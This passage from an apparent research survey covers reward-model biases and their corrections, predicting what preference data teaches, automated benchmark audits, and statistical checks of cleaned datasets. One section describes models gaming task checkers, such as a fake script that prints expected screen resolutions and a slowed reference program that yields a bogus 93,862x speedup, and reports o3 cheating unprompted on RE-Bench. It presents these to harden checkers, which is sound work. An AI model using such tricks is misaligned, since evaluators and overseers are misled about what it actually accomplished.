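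Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs of answers from the reward models' training data. When only one answer contained jargon, the annotators had preferred it 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify such weak patterns.

Their correction adds counterfactual pairs. They take a pair in which neither answer has the unwanted feature, have GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and keep the original preferred answer as the better one. They then train the reward model further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature, in some cases with ordinary pairs mixed in. These are the changes in percentage points:

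| Feature | Change in how often the model chose the exaggerated answer | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

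The correction clearly helped with vagueness and jargon. For the other three features, the changes could be due to chance. The small increases in disagreement for flattery and lists would make sense, because the models had not favoured either more than people did, and the new pairs trained them to favour both less.

The new pairs could also contain a cleaning artefact. GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected answers, so signs of its rewriting predict rejection. This probably doesn't explain the improvements in the table, because both answers in every test pair were rewritten. For the same reason, the test can't show whether the reward models learned to penalise GPT-4o's style.

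### When a correction moves the bias

A reward model that stops favouring long answers may come to favour something else. For *Reward Bias Substitution*, researchers tested this by training a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, with the reward

score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100.

With λ at 8, a 200-token answer loses 16 points and a 150-token answer loses 12, so the longer one must be better by more than 4 points to win. The researchers trained four models at each of three penalty levels. These are the averages with no penalty and with the strongest one:

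| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of that confidence for separating right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so reinforcement learning alone was not the cause. The researchers suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, which makes answers seem more confident. Shorter answers may also leave a model less room to work out a fact, so overconfidence may not account for all of the lost accuracy. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and flattery didn't change measurably, so the correction would have seemed successful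 to someone who checked only those measures and length.

The same researchers re-tested a published correction that estimates how reward depends on length and subtracts the estimated effect. Across five reward models, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but that figure pools answers to different questions. Among answers to the same question, the four most advanced reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this new bias was stronger than the original one. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a method for removing length bias instead strengthened it in one reward model, raising the correlation between reward and length from 0.369 to 0.441 on new data.

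Testing a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers can't rule out these failures. Reinforcement learning pushes a language model towards high-scoring answers, which may be unlike any in the collection. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that a correction can produce identical results on the fixed collection whether it removes a bias, shifts it to another feature or overcorrects. The outcome can depend on which language model the developer trains. To tell these outcomes apart, the developer has to train a language model with the corrected reward, then measure both the quality of its answers and its other biases, although this will miss any bias that nobody decides to measure.

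None of the 30 published correction studies in the survey reports enough evidence to certify that its correction succeeded. In five, answer quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 showed that quality improved after optimisation but did not report the necessary measurements of other biases. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on quality.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that earlier methods generally tackle a single bias, which researchers must identify first. Automatic search can help identify biases, and Ravuru and Srivastava found some readable patterns when they ran their search on a benchmark for reward models.

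### Predicting what a preference dataset will teach

In June 2026, Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, published a method for finding such patterns before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested it mainly on Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to build the Olmo language models. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

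The method works as follows:

1. Run both answers in every pair through the language model, and translate its internal activity into a large set of specific features. Combine features that tend to be active together into broader concepts, such as refusing a request.
2. Group pairs whose answers involve similar concepts, ignoring which answer was preferred.
3. For each group and concept, calculate how much more often the concept appears in preferred answers than in rejected ones.
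4. Subtract the same figure for the rest of the dataset. Keep results that point the same way in two separate halves of the data, and rank them by size.

Suppose that refusals appear in 20% of the preferred answers to a group of dangerous requests and 50% of the rejected ones, a difference of −30 points. If the difference elsewhere is −5 points, the group's result is −30 − (−5) = −25 points. This predicts that training will make the model refuse dangerous requests less often. Step 4 matters because preferred answers may be longer and therefore contain more of many concepts.

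Bhalla and colleagues checked the predictions by comparing the model's answers before and after DPO training. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much different concepts changed (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method, which looks for changes in response to particular kinds of question, explained only 58%. Many of its groups each made up about 0.1% of the data, often too little to change the model noticeably. Both checks used questions from Dolci, so they don't show how well the predictions hold for other kinds of question.

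The method found that Dolci rewards several behaviours its builders probably did not intend. Some pairs reward harmful answers to requests presented as fiction, and models trained on Dolci did refuse fewer harmful requests. Goodfire's own account, *Predictive Data Debugging*, describes other examples. The trained model praised users who asked nonsensical physics questions, although flattery hardly changed overall. It also gave more links in answers about sensitive topics, and almost all of them were invented. One group of pairs, which few people would think to write a test for, rewarded detailed stories about fish dying from the smell of characters passing gas in a pond.

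The researchers also planted a habit of mentioning goblins in 5% of the training data, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers. They suppressed this habit in several ways, such as subtracting a goblin score from the reward. They built a goblin detector from labelled examples, so the results are better evidence that they can suppress a known habit than that they can discover an unknown one.

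Suppressing natural habits was harder. Targeting one kind of formatting, such as bold text, also reduced the model's use of emojis, tables and other decorations. This is the opposite of the Whac-a-Mole effect, in which suppressing one cue strengthens others. The wider reduction may be welcome for formatting, but the correction still affected more than its target. More specific detectors reduced the side effects but also removed less of the targeted habit.

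The researchers also tried to prevent four habits that appear only with certain questions, including the flattery about physics and the invented links. The best correction reduced each habit on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. The model still became somewhat more willing to write fish stories after the researchers deleted the matching pairs. An earlier training stage had used a much larger group of similar examples, which they hadn't deleted. They could look for that source because Ai2, which makes the Olmo models, gives researchers access to the whole training process.

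*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to predict how training will change a model's behaviour, without comparing preferred and rejected answers. Before any training on the candidate data, the method averages the model's internal representations of that data, adds the average to the model's activity, and checks how its answers change.

### Auditing tasks for flaws

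A task has a shortcut if its checker passes work that doesn't do the task. Automatic auditors look for this flaw and also for checkers that reject correct work, which is a flaw but not a shortcut. They usually find both by comparing the parts of a task with each other.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, checker and software setup, and asks it to find contradictions. BenchGuard found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis whose tasks nine subject experts had helped to review before release. The benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. In one task, the instructions ask for a list of drugs written as chemical formulas in a notation called SMILES, but the checker looks for the name "Foscarnet", so a model that followed the instructions would fail.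 Auditing 50 complex biology tasks with five models cost less than $15.

Auto Benchmark Audit applies a similar idea on a larger scale. One AI agent gathers a benchmark's files, and another inspects each task, cites its evidence and suggests a repair. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported a major flaw in 25.7% of the tasks, with rates ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment.

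Both tools miss flaws and raise false alarms. The table compares their findings with flaws that people had confirmed, counting only exact matches and using the same model, Claude Opus 4.6:

| Benchmark | Auditor | Known flaws found | Findings that match a known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Auto Benchmark Audit | 14 of 21 | 58.3% |
| BixBench | Auto Benchmark Audit | 15 of 24 | 50.0% |
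| BixBench | BenchGuard | 13 of 24 | 38.7% |
| ScienceAgentBench | Auto Benchmark Audit | 10 of 12 | 40.7% |
| ScienceAgentBench | BenchGuard | 10 of 12 | not reported |

BenchGuard found 20 of the 24 flaws in BixBench when it used five models instead of one. Its result on ScienceAgentBench is weaker evidence of what it misses, because BenchGuard itself discovered the 12 known flaws there.

The last column understates precision, since a finding that matches no known flaw may still be correct. When people reviewed 11 findings about Terminal-Bench 2 tasks that the maintainers had not listed for repair, they fully agreed with eight. The auditor reported major flaws in 25.7% of the 34,285 tasks. If the same share of findings were correct everywhere, about 19% of the tasks would have a real major flaw. Flaws that the auditor missed would raise that figure.

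Dropping the flawed tasks raised models' average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work at a computer's command line. Models must therefore have done worse on the dropped tasks than on the others. This suggests that many of the flaws blocked honest work rather than allowing shortcuts, since removing shortcuts would tend to lower the scores of models that had been using them. However, an auditor that only flagged difficult tasks would also raise scores, so the increase can't replace checking the findings by hand.

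### Repairing checkers and attacking them again

The direct way to find an exploitable checker is to ask a model to cheat. Zhong and colleagues did this with three leading models on 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. The models saw the instructions but not the checkers' code, and they managed to cheat on 323 tasks (16%). One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. A model instead replaced the program that reports the resolutions with a script that prints the expected text.

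Some models also cheat without being asked. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that OpenAI's o3 did so in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills.

The number of exploitable tasks is uncertain. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports 409 exploitable tasks out of 1,860. The later paper counts 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 as exploitable, while the earlier one counts 13. Both report 3,632 successful cheats in total, so the difference may come from how they counted tasks that appear in more than one benchmark.

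Both teams repair checkers with a loop of three AI agents. A hacker tries to pass without doing the task. If it succeeds, a fixer changes the checker to block that trick. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the program keeps the repair only if the solver passes. The hacker then attacks the repaired checker, and the loop continues until the hacker fails or the budget runs out.

Unlike the eventual attackers, the hacker can read the checker's code. On one KernelBench task, it noticed that the checker divides the reference program's running time by the new program's, so it slowed down the reference program and got a reported speedup of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts without access to the code found this trick.

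The loop cut the success rate of publicly known exploits from 62% to zero on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on Terminal-Bench tasks. KernelBench's tasks share one checker, so a repair made for one task protects all of them, while Terminal-Bench's tasks have many different checkers.

For KernelBench, the researchers replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution to save computing time. The fixer then blocked a standard way of loading compiled code along with the real exploits, so correct solutions that loaded code this way would have failed. The reference solution didn't reveal the mistake because it never used that method.

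Zeng and colleagues added a further defence. Their program copies only the files the task asks for into a separate environment and runs the checker there, so a model can't tamper with the checker directly. They used a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to repair 102 Terminal-Bench tasks and then had stronger ones attack them. These are the shares of attempts by Claude Opus 5 that succeeded:

| State of the tasks | Honest attempts | Cheating without help | Cheating with known exploits | Cheating with the checker's code |
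|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate environment only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| One repair, with validation | 93.8% | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| One repair, without validation | 83.0% | 18.6% | 8.8% | 72.5% |
| Repeated repairs, with validation | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

The single repairs used up to 15 successful attacks collected in advance, but they still blocked less cheating than repeated repairs. Validation includes replaying known good solutions and having the solver make a fresh attempt. Leaving it out made a single repair stricter but lowered honest success by about 11 points.

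After all the repairs, an attacker with the checker's code still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts. Trying each successful exploit on the original checker would help to show which ones already worked before the repairs and which the repairs created.

### Identifiers in tool outputs

Models often receive text from other programs while working on a task, and that text can reveal the answer. In *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict whether an immune cell's receptor will bind to a particular protein fragment. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on examples that included the outputs of five analysis tools. It reached an AUC of 0.814 on protein fragments absent from its training data, compared with 0.493 for a model without the tools. The tools seemed to provide useful biological evidence.

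The first stage of their audit trains a simple probe on the text from each tool separately. A probe given all five outputs together did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.488, while one given only the third tool's output reached 0.637. When the researchers added the other outputs one at a time, the AUC fell steadily back to 0.488 because the irrelevant text obscured the cue. Giving a probe more of the input can therefore prevent it from detecting a shortcut.

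The third tool's output included a file name containing the identifier of a protein structure in a public database, and some identifiers were more common among pairs that bind. Looking up just two digits of the identifier predicted binding with an AUC of 0.697. A probe that used short strings of characters found this cue, but one that used whole words found nothing.

The second stage tests whether the language model uses what the probe found. The researchers replaced every identifier in the test examples with a placeholder and ran the same trained model again. Its AUC fell from 0.814 to 0.497. When they hid the protein fragments instead, as a control, the AUC was 0.815. Missing text alone therefore doesn't explain the fall, although removing the identifiers may have removed other information associated with them.

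The experiment covers one task and one small model. It also leaves the training data unchanged, so it doesn't show whether the tools' biological measurements are useless or whether the model ignored them because the identifiers were easier to learn from. Finding out would require training a new model on examples without the identifiers.

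## Checking that a cleaned dataset is clean

The immune-cell study shows how easily a search for shortcuts can miss them. Someone who had run only the probe with all five tool outputs would have called the data clean.

A probe's score is a lower bound, as Brown and colleagues note of their stress test. If a probe predicts 60% of new labels from part of the input, a stronger one given the same part might predict 80%. Even if a probe does no better than guessing, a different probe, or the same one with more training data, might still predict the labels.

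The six-feature probe's AUC on the cleaned version of TruthfulQA is 0.528, but Namjoo and colleagues report no result for a stronger answer-only probe on the same 476 pairs. Their closest test used the uncleaned data and added words such as "without", "unable" and "rarely" to the probe's list of negations. The AUC hardly changed, so the probe was probably not missing many negations. The test did not examine vocabulary, topic or sentence structure.

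One of their results suggests that some of the signal survived. They trained the six-feature probe on the cleaned pairs and tested it on their 131 ordinary factual questions. It chose the true answer 67.9% of the time, compared with 59.5% after training on all 790 pairs. The probe could barely separate the answers in the cleaned data, but the weights it learned, however small, still worked on these questions. Luck may have helped, because the signal was so faint and there were so few questions.

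### Cues that appear only in the full input

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset that every partial-input probe would pass and that any full model could solve without reading it. They took sentence pairs from SNLI and added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F). The two words together give the label:

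| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and every column, so a single code word gives no information about the label. But a model that receives both sentences can get every item right from the code words alone.

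Feng and colleagues then looked for natural cues of this kind in SNLI itself. A BERT classifier given only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%. The gain equals 15% of the items the hypothesis-only model got wrong, which researchers usually label "hard" and treat as free of shortcuts. In one of these items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying", the added noun is "camera", and the correct label is contradiction. The most similar training items were also contradictions, in which children smile at cameras. Feng and colleagues count this as an artefact because the noun looks useless to a person. This is debatable, since people do tend to smile for cameras, but the model certainly hasn't compared the two sentences.

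Feng and colleagues argue that an auditor cannot test for every possible cue, because anyone who could write down all the necessary tests would already have a set of rules that solves the task.

### How small a bias can a word test detect?

The test for suspicious single words from Gardner and colleagues has a limit that anyone can calculate in advance. With two labels, a rejection probability of r in their model of biased collection gives a word's favoured label a share of 1/(2 − r), which exceeds one half by r / (2(2 − r)). Putting that excess into the formula for z and solving for n, the number of times the word must occur, gives

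n = (z* × (2 − r) / r)²,

where z* is the score needed to flag a word. With 28,000 words and a 1% chance of any false alarm, z* is about 4.96.

If the bias r is 0.2, the word must occur about (4.96 × 1.8 / 0.2)² ≈ 2,000 times. If r is 0.02, it must occur about 240,000 times. At these counts the test detects the bias only about half the time, because the observed share falls below its expected value in about half of samples. For a 90% chance of detecting a bias of 0.2, the word must occur about 3,100 times.

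The same formula shows what a dataset of a given size can hide:

| Times the word occurs | Share with one label needed to flag it | Rejection bias that produces this share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74.8% | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 57.8% | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 52.5% | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 50.8% | 0.03 |

A word that occurs 100 times, 70 of them with the same label, would pass the test. In a dataset of a few thousand short texts, most words are rarer than that, so the dataset can pass just because it is small. Gardner and colleagues saw this in SNLI, where a random 24% of the data had far fewer flagged words than the whole, even though the sentences came from the same writers with the same habits.

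Probes have the same weakness. In the audit by Namjoo and colleagues, the inference dataset RTE had an AUC of exactly 0.500, which is chance level, while VitaminC, a set of factual claims, had 0.550. But RTE could have a surface shortcut as strong as VitaminC's, because its sample had only 277 items and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.435 to 0.571. VitaminC had 54,012 items, and its interval runs from 0.548 to 0.552. An auditor who wants to show that a dataset is clean should therefore report the upper end of the interval. For the cleaned TruthfulQA, that is 0.557, and even this figure doesn't account for the filter having chosen these pairs to lower the same score.

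### Five checks

No single test covers all the ways in which cleaning can fail, but these five, run in this order, cover most of them:

| Check | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Audit again with probes that played no part in the cleaning | Residual shortcuts outside the coverage, and artefacts that predict the label directly |
| Compare with random removal or random edits | Apparent improvements that any smaller or edited dataset would show |
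| Train a classifier to tell edited items from unedited ones, and see whether its score tracks the label | Traces of editing, including those that people can't see |
| Count how many planted cues the search found | Blind spots in the search itself |
| Test trained models on data where the cue is reversed | Continued reliance on the cue |

Planting has to happen before the cleaning starts, although the results come in later.

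The new probes should be of a different kind from the one that guided the cleaning. In the earlier example of 200 answers, a rule that combined negation and length still worked after each had been balanced. Logistic regression on those two features would give both a weight of zero, because it can only add their effects. A small decision tree would find the rule. At least one probe should therefore be able to combine features, and at least one should receive some of every part of the input, as the model with the extra noun did. Related items, such as the two answers to one question, must be kept together in either the training or the test data.

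Comparing with random removal matters most for tests that depend on sample size. Gardner and colleagues applied their word test to the SNLI items that dataset cartography had classified as "ambiguous", meaning that a model's predictions for them varied during training. Any subset would have fewer flagged words than the whole dataset, but this one also had far fewer than a random sample of the same size. AUC doesn't fall with dataset size in this way. When Namjoo and colleagues deleted random pairs from TruthfulQA, leaving between 408 and 588, their probe's average AUC stayed between 0.710 and 0.716.

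For cleaning by editing, the equivalent is to apply edits at random. On the bird photographs with two shortcuts, Alavi found that random edits from the available library raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 76.3%. The same number of chosen edits raised it to 98.2%, so most of the gain came from choosing the edits.

### Telling edited items from unedited ones

People are poor judges of whether an edit has left a trace. The best evidence comes from "Name That Dataset", a game Torralba and Efros introduced in 2011, in which the player has to say which dataset a picture comes from. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) used three huge collections of internet pictures, chosen for their variety. With three collections, random guessing is right a third of the time.

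Their network identified the source of 84.7% of new pictures. Twenty volunteers, all with a background in machine learning, averaged 45.4%, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. The 14 with computer vision experience did no better on average than the others. A network with only 7,000 parameters, which is very small by current standards, reached 72.4%.

To find out what the networks had learned, Liu and He blurred the pictures, added noise, changed the colours and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. Accuracy never fell below 68%, so they concluded that low-level traces were not the main explanation. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) disagree. The collections differ in the original size of their pictures, and resizing them all to one format leaves faint patterns that depend on that size. Saleknia and Sabokrou replaced the photographs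 with computer-generated images that had no meaningful content, and networks could still tell the collections apart well. When they grouped the real pictures by content, without using the dataset labels, the groups matched the datasets little better than chance.

The last result is weaker than it sounds, because grouping follows whatever varies most, perhaps animals versus buildings, and could miss a smaller difference in content between the collections. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) tries to determine which differences matter by transforming the pictures so that only one type of information remains. The dispute hardly matters when checking a cleaned dataset, because a trace of resizing can become a shortcut as easily as a difference in content. A grouping method designed to ignore such traces would therefore be unsuitable for this check.

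To adapt the game, an auditor trains a network to tell original pictures from edited versions of the same pictures. This pairing stops the network from succeeding through differences in subject matter. Both versions of a picture must also fall on the same side of the split between training and test data. As a control, Liu and He divided a single unedited collection at random and trained the same network to tell the parts apart. On small sets, it memorised every training picture but was right on about 33% of new pictures, the rate expected by chance.

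A classifier's failure is again weak evidence if its training set was small. Liu and He's network scored 43.2%, slightly worse than the volunteers, when trained on 10,000 pictures per collection without random variation of the images. With a million per collection, it scored 76.8%. Random cropping and similar variations raised the score for 10,000 pictures to 72.4%, so they are worth using when an auditor has few edited items.

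If the network succeeds, the next step is to see whether its score predicts the label. In the earlier skin lesion example, a program painted out rulers in 400 of 1,000 malignant pictures and 100 of 1,000 benign ones. Suppose a network detects those edits perfectly. A random malignant picture then scores higher than a random benign one when only the malignant one was edited (0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of the time), and the two tie 58% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.36 + 0.29 = 0.65 for malignancy, from the traces of editing alone. If the program had edited 250 pictures in each class, the AUC would be 0.5.

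With an AUC of 0.5, the dataset could still contain the kind of combined cue described for rewritten SNLI pairs, where signs of editing predict the label only together with the original phrase. To check for this, the auditor can use a probe to predict the label from both the network's score and the cue that the cleaning targeted.

If the program has edited every item, the network can still score how strong the trace is in each. The auditor then compares the scores between classes. Because the scores may reflect ordinary differences between malignant and benign lesions, the auditor also runs the same network on the originals as a baseline.

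### Planting cues to measure recall

A search that finds three shortcuts may have found all of them or a small fraction. Planting cues in a copy of the dataset helps because the auditor knows how many there are. Someone adds the cues at several strengths and frequencies, and another person or program runs the search without knowing what was added. The search's recall is the share of the planted cues it finds.

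Alavi's eight planted cues revealed that the search based on changed predictions can miss shortcuts when a classifier uses more than one. Suppose the core feature contributes 1 point to a classifier's score and two shortcuts contribute 0.8 each, for a total of 2.6. Reversing either shortcut lowers the score to 1.0, which is still positive, so the prediction doesn't change and neither shortcut seems to matter. Reversing both lowers it to −0.6 and makes the prediction wrong. Without the planted cues, finding no shortcuts with this search would have suggested that the dataset was clean.

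Decoys are also useful for measuring false positives, because a search that flags everything has perfect recall. When Alavi used simple pixel changes as the standard for a harmless edit, the search wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos, such as swapping one background for another of the same type. It also confirmed 9 of 28 cues that the model had already learned to ignore. Using the placebos as the standard reduced both figures to zero, although Alavi made that change after seeing the problem.

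Finding every planted cue is weak evidence of high recall when only a few were planted. If a search finds eight out of eight, its true recall for cues of that kind could still be as low as 69% (at 95% confidence, since 0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). With 20 out of 20, the figure is 86%. These figures apply to natural shortcuts only if they resemble the planted cues. Natural shortcuts are probably harder to find, because people can plant only cues they have thought of.

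### Reversing the cue

A successful probe shows that a cue exists, but not that a trained model uses it. Testing the model on data with the cue reversed gives better evidence of whether it does, provided that the reversal changes nothing else. Meeting that condition is difficult, as the flipped questions that Namjoo and colleagues wrote for TruthfulQA show. A language model had to write false answers full of negations, but early on it kept writing true ones. For a question about ostriches burying their heads in sand, for instance, an answer meant to be false becomes correct if it begins "There is no head-burying behavior".

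The researchers rewrote the instructions and added automatic checks of style, polarity and truth. They kept 131 pairs from 240 drafts and verified every label by hand. Even so, an automatic judge flagged 40 of the 111 pairs written under the new instructions as having false answers that no longer made quite the same claim as their plain versions. In one flagged draft, a claim about juice cleanses had become a claim about people with a sluggish liver. A model might fail on such questions because they are odd rather than because it relies on negation.

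*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests language models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong. It moves one cue in the record of a failed run and leaves the error where it was. If the judge's answer changes, moving the cue must have caused the change. The paper also measures accuracy, because a judge can depend on a cue without placing the error at the cue's new position.

### An error bound for one classifier

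Alavi gives a guaranteed upper limit on how often a particular classifier will be wrong when someone edits its inputs, which is stronger than a list of checks. If an edit leaves the correct label alone, the classifier can be wrong about the edited picture only if it was already wrong about the original or if the edit changed its prediction. Its error rate on edited pictures is therefore at most its ordinary error rate plus the share of predictions that the edits change.

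The rest of the formula allows for limited samples and imperfect edits:

error ≤ e + ε(n, α/3) + the largest value, over all T types of edit, of [c + ε(m, α/(3T))] / (1 − d).

Here e is the error measured on n ordinary items, and c is the share of m accepted edits that changed the prediction. The function ε(n, β) = √(ln(1/β) / (2n)) is a margin for chance variation in the sample, and α is the accepted risk that the whole statement is false. Someone also checks a sample of the accepted edits to find d, an upper limit on the true share of accepted edits that changed the core feature. Dividing by 1 − d is necessary because these edits may dilute the effect of the others.

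Suppose a classifier gets 5% of 5,000 ordinary items wrong. There are three types of edit. For each type, 4% of 2,000 accepted edits changed the prediction, and an audit of 300 found three bad ones. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Measured error | | 5.0% |
| Margin for 5,000 items | √(ln 60 / 10,000) | 2.0% |
| Changed predictions | | 4.0% |
| Margin for 2,000 edits | √(ln 180 / 4,000) | 3.6% |
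| Upper limit on bad edits | 3 found in 300 | 3.6% |
| Effect of the edits | (4.0% + 3.6%) / 0.964 | 7.9% |
| Bound | 5.0% + 2.0% + 7.9% | 14.9% |

The classifier's error is therefore at most about 15% on ordinary items, on items with any one of the three edits, and on any mixture of these. Four times as many ordinary items and edits would halve both margins and lower the bound to about 12%. Unlimited data would lower it only to about 9%, because the formula counts every changed prediction as a new mistake, although some changes correct old ones.

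The bound held in all 200 of Alavi's simulated repetitions, but in practice it tends to be loose. On the bird photographs it was between 7.8% and 8.9%, while the measured error was between 1.6% and 1.8%. On the pictures of cats and dogs it averaged 40%, compared with a measured error of 27%.

The guarantee requires the ordinary items, the edits and the audit all to be fresh, because data that helped to choose the classifier or the edits would make the result too favourable. The auditors must make no mistakes, and the validator's decisions must not depend on what is in the picture. In the extreme case, a validator accepts edits only for pictures that the classifier already gets wrong, and those edits never change its prediction. The true error on the edited pictures is then 100%, but the formula, with the sample sizes above, gives about 11%.

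Even when the conditions hold, the bound doesn't cover shortcuts that none of the edits touch, or pictures in which two cues change at once, where the Whac-a-Mole experiments found the largest losses. It also doesn't cover a group in which the cue always points to the wrong label. For example, if a program picks new backgrounds at random from land and water, about half the birds get the type they already had. A 4% rate of changed predictions could then mean 8% among the birds whose background type changed.

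An editor that fails silently has the same effect. An accepted edit that leaves the old background in place preserves the label, so it counts as valid, but it will rarely change a prediction. When Alavi trained classifiers on generated edits, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits had switched the background. Unless someone also checks that the cue has changed, a worse editor will make the bound look better.

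The bound also applies only to one trained classifier, not to the dataset itself. Anyone who trains another model on the same cleaned data has to measure the changed predictions again. Benchmark builders can't know which models people will test, so they have no classifier to certify.
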